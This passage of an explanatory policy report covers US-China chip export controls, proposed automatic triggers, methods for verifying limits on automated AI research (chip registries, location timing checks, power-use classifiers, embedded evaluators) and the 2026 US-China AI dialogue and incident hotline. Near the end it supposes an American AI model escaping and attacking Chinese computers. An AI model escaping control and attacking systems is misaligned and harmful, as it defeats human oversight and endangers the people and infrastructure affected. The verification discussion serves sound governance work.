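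A very large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that China might act before an American advantage became permanent. It might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt American AI development. A war in Taiwan could cut off TSMC's chips and slow AI everywhere, but it would do terrible harm. Nobody can give a good probability that China would act this way, but the risk probably rises if it comes to believe that it is about to lose permanently.

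### What if superintelligence isn't imminent?

In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), Mark MacCarthy argues that the value of chip controls depends on how soon very powerful AI will arrive. He begins with an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They reasoned that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals would find it hard to copy quickly, so the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

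MacCarthy accepts that if superintelligence were close and required chips that only America had, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. He cites *Chip War* author Chris Miller, who says the real reason for the 2022 controls was that White House officials had concluded advanced chips would drive AI progress. The pace of AI was therefore part of the reason for the controls from the start, even though BIS cited military uses and surveillance to justify them.

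But MacCarthy thought in February 2026 that progress had levelled off. In his view, larger models were bringing only modest gains, rival models were becoming hard to tell apart, and future progress would come mainly from useful applications. If so, he argued, strict controls would do little to protect a decisive lead, and they would cost American companies sales in the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese suppliers. He also doubted that the controls worked, because Zhipu had built GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities, entirely on Chinese chips.

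His claim about a plateau has turned out to be wrong. IFP describes Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cyber capabilities, and METR's November assessment found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. GLM-5 shows that a company can build a good model on Chinese chips, but not that China has enough of them to run automated research on the scale American companies can.

MacCarthy's conditional argument could still be right even though he was wrong about the facts. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is imminent, and fast progress doesn't prove that it is. But Sullivan and Feldman's two cases leave out a third, in which AI becomes very good at cyberattacks or research without becoming superintelligent. A lead of several months could matter a lot in that case, particularly if companies used the time to fix vulnerable software.

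The cost of controls also depends on whether China lets companies buy the chips. Beijing has been reluctant to let them buy the H200, so looser controls may bring in much less revenue than MacCarthy expected, at least while China wants to build its own chip industry.

Someone who thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years has a stronger reason both to restrict chips and to slow development by making companies wait than someone who thinks it is decades away.

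New chip controls probably matter most if the crucial period in AI development comes a few years after they take effect. Chips stay in data centres for years, so a ban introduced shortly before that period would leave China with most of the compute it needed. If the period is a decade away, China may have built its own chip supply by then.

### Should controls tighten automatically as automation rises?

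Congress could turn Sullivan and Feldman's advice into an automatic rule. The rule might require BIS to stop approving H200 sales and to lower the threshold for renting chips abroad if AI systems began doing more than half of the research at any leading company. Companies would know the rule in advance, and a president couldn't ignore it for the sake of a trade deal.

Sullivan and Feldman based their advice on a broad judgement about the future of AI and didn't propose a measurement of this kind. IFP proposes thresholds for limits on automated research, but it wants tighter chip controls now, whether or not anyone crosses those thresholds. MacCarthy's argument would support loosening controls when progress slows. Lifland would try to slow China only after talks had failed.

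Timing is the main difficulty with an automatic rule. Suppose China's compute would normally grow 2.6 times a year, as the world's recently did, and a new rule stopped this growth at once. After three months, China would still have about 79% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after a year about 38%. Real controls would slow China less, because it makes some of its own chips. If automated research sped up sharply within a few months, a rule triggered by the speed-up would hardly affect China before the most important decisions were made.

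Chinese companies would also see the threshold approaching and stockpile chips before BIS acted, as they have done ahead of earlier restrictions.

The choice of measurement would create further problems, because the best data on automation come from American AI companies, some of which want tighter controls on their Chinese competitors. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. A company with that view would have a reason to report faster automation if the only result was a ban on sales to China, but it would have a reason to be more careful if the report also triggered a waiting period at home.

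An automatic rule would also punish China for what American companies did. Chinese developers would lose access to chips as American research accelerated, just when both governments had the most to gain from an agreement. Chinese leaders could see this as the closing window that Bauschard describes. A trigger based on automation in China would be fairer, but American officials know much less about what happens inside Chinese companies.

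Automatic triggers work better for limits on domestic research than for export controls. A company can stop using a new model on the day it crosses a threshold and can move chips to other work within a week, as OpenAI did in August. Chip controls take much longer to have a large effect, so a government that expects to need them has to impose them before the evidence is complete.

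## Could limits on AI research be verified?

A government can enforce limits on its own companies with audits, court orders and fines, and IFP thinks this may be possible today without new technology. A limit shared with China is harder to enforce, because each country would gain by breaking it while the other complied. Neither has much reason to sign unless it expects to be able to detect cheating by the other.

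### What would inspectors have to check?

Suppose the United States and China had both adopted a 75-day waiting period, and a developer had just finished training a model called Heron. Chinese inspectors would need to know where the developer kept its chips, including any it hadn't declared. They would also need to know whether those chips were training a model, running one or idle. If the chips were running Heron, the inspectors would need to know whether it was serving customers or helping to build its successor.

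Distinguishing AI research from ordinary use is the hardest part, because an AI doing research does much the same things as a customer's coding assistant. Both read text, write programs and run them, so a power meter might not show any difference. Inspectors would have to look at the content. Scher suggests scanning every request and answer with a classifier, as many companies already do to catch prohibited uses. Adding AI research to the prohibited list would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier scanned everything would be hard.

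Even an inspector who could read everything might struggle to apply some rules. Anthropic's 14-day trial exempts safety research, which overlaps with research on capabilities. IFP says a similar rule, which would allow reinforcement learning only to make a model better aligned, may be impossible to verify even in principle. A ban on all large training runs would be much easier to check. IFP therefore warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing" without better verification.

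Automation also makes monitoring researchers less useful. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people might report it.

### Finding the chips

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips. These are some of the ratings:

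| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Confirm that declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Show that a site does a lot of computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| Classifying work by its power and network use | Show whether chips are training a model | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| Chip registry | Record who owns each chip | Needs engineering |
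| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Needs engineering |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Check the developer's description of it | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Measure how much computing it has done | Needs research |
| Off-switches in the chip | Stop a chip that has no valid licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Prevent a training run from starting without consent | Speculative |

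The methods a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Ansari based the ratings on published work, without a formal survey of experts, and notes that secret work may be further along.

A registry would give each chip a number and record its owners from the factory until someone destroys it. This is practical because few factories make advanced chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips below the 14-nanometre generation. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium, but those materials are radioactive, so detectors at a border can find them. Smuggled chips emit nothing similar for detectors to find. A new registry would also start with gaps, because companies have already sold millions of chips.

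A server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip registered in Malaysia but running in Shanghai couldn't answer a Malaysian server that quickly. If a chip never replies, the check can't show where it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's new tracking software and the Chip Security Act are also meant to verify where chips are.

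Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from large ones, but eight H100s are enough for a lot of useful research, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Inspectors could still make secret research less useful by reviewing the code for every training run on large, declared clusters. A developer that had secretly found a better algorithm couldn't use it there without inspectors seeing an unfamiliar method. This check would fail if the developer also had a large secret data centre.

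Governments can look for computing sites in another country without its help. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and banned interference with that monitoring. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power in a similar way, and expects any early agreement to depend heavily on them.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

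Inspectors could attach meters to a data centre's existing equipment and record limited information such as power use. Large training runs tend to use more power and cause big, coordinated peaks, while running a finished model can use less power, with smaller swings. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But these results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against owners who disguise their work.

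Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 workloads are forbidden training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted work. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted workloads, so about five in six alarms would be false. Meters can therefore help inspectors decide where to look, but they can't prove a breach.

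Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare what each chip did, then repeat a random sample of the work. If they repeat 1% of all jobs and the owner has falsely declared 100, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

With 300 false declarations, the chance of detection rises to 95%. This assumes that repeating a job always exposes a false declaration. A developer could save copies of the model's weights during training, and inspectors could recompute the steps between two copies. Ansari finds that no existing method for this is provably secure or ready for frontier training runs.

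Repeating a job shows what the chip computed, but not what the work was for. If Heron wrote a program for its successor and the developer declared this as ordinary coding, inspectors who repeated the job would get the same program and couldn't tell that the declaration was false. IFP suggests that a trusted AI system could read the confidential records, report only whether the company had kept to the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Because a company might find ways to fool such an inspector, IFP would combine it with other methods.

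Chips could provide some of the evidence. Nvidia's H100 can already produce secure reports about the software it runs, but Ansari notes that the secure mode does not yet work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Future chips might count their own operations, or stop working unless a government renewed their licence. One proposed off-switch would fit easily on a chip, since its 10,000 small security circuits would use at most 400 million transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. But nobody has manufactured this design or tested it against physical attack, and few countries would want to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

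A government that signed a treaty might also tamper with its own chips. Ansari argues that altering chips one at a time in a laboratory is too slow for thousands of them, so it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A flaw inserted during design or manufacturing would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### Evaluators inside the company

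Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They can read research plans and ask why a team needs more chips, so they are better placed than any meter to tell whether Heron is working on its successor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. The evaluators' access was still incomplete then.

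A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, could learn valuable secrets. Scher suggests that software could review a company's code and report only the findings that matter for compliance. Each government would then have to trust the software and be sure that the company had given it all the relevant code.

Evaluators can't inspect a project they don't know about. Scher would rely mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the other methods for surveillance or political repression.

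Scher's paper considers a complete halt to certain research. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the guess speculative. The guess is also of little use for judging a waiting period, under which most AI research would stay legal and a company could hide forbidden work among permitted work.

### What could be ready in time?

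Ansari cites an estimate that the new chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. If AI research is fully automated by 2028, as some company leaders expect, the first agreement would have to work with existing chips.

Governments may also have limited time to require such features, because they can do so only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari roughly estimates that this could stop being true between 2032 and 2036.

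IFP wants the government to speed up work on verification by creating an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with industry. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, and pay technical teams to build the tools. It would also give the teams hardware to test and possibly break. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, which few researchers can afford. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification.

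The plan includes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for proving that someone else had cheated. This could expose weaknesses in the verification tools before a real agreement depended on them. The consortium would also coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

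IFP admits that a contest can't match the efforts of a hostile intelligence service, and that foreign governments might trust tools less if the United States had helped develop them, but it thinks speed matters more. Putting speed first makes sense for prototypes, but China would presumably want its own engineers to examine any device before allowing it into a Chinese data centre.

### Do export controls make chips easier to count?

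Companies that apply for export licences have to tell the government who is buying their chips. IFP wants BIS to make sure that American chipmakers track their customers, and to use the information for a chip registry. The registry would be most complete if nearly all AI chips came from American companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would help to ensure that they did.

But controls also lead buyers to hide their chips, which leaves worse records than legal sales would have. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 differ by more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

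Export controls may also push China to make more of its own chips, and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect this. If Huawei sells a chip to another Chinese company, the United States gets no record of the sale, and Nvidia's software can't track the chip. Outsiders could count these chips accurately only if China let them inspect its factories and accounts.

Someone who cares most about a verifiable agreement might therefore want strict controls on chipmaking equipment but some legal sales of chips that report their location. The equipment controls would limit how many uncounted chips China could make, and the legal sales would reduce demand for smuggled ones. However, every chip sold to China would shrink the American lead, and Beijing might also refuse chips that report to American auditors.

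### What the United States and China agreed

After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had discussed AI during trade talks in September, shortly before President Xi came to Washington.

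The official American account of Xi's visit is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence".

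*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes China's State Council, which published almost the same words but called the technology AI. The State Council said the next exchange would take place "in" November, while the White House said "by" November.

These passages contain no limits on research, training or chips, and no inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no starting date for the incident hotline and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what information each side would share. We therefore cannot tell whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face would qualify.

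A hotline can't verify a limit, because it depends on a country choosing to report its own problems. It could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, for example, Washington could use the hotline to explain that it had not ordered the attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the United States and China planned to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day that BIS's restrictions on renting chips took effect. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. Chinese state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called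 for the two countries to cooperate in keeping AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. None of these statements included a limit on AI research.

IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare for such a limit in case they need one. They could write common guidelines on the risks of automated research. They could also discuss which verification tools they would accept and whether to inspect each other or have a third party do it. Sharing test methods would be a useful first step, because a joint limit on how fast capabilities grow would require both countries to measure them in the same way.
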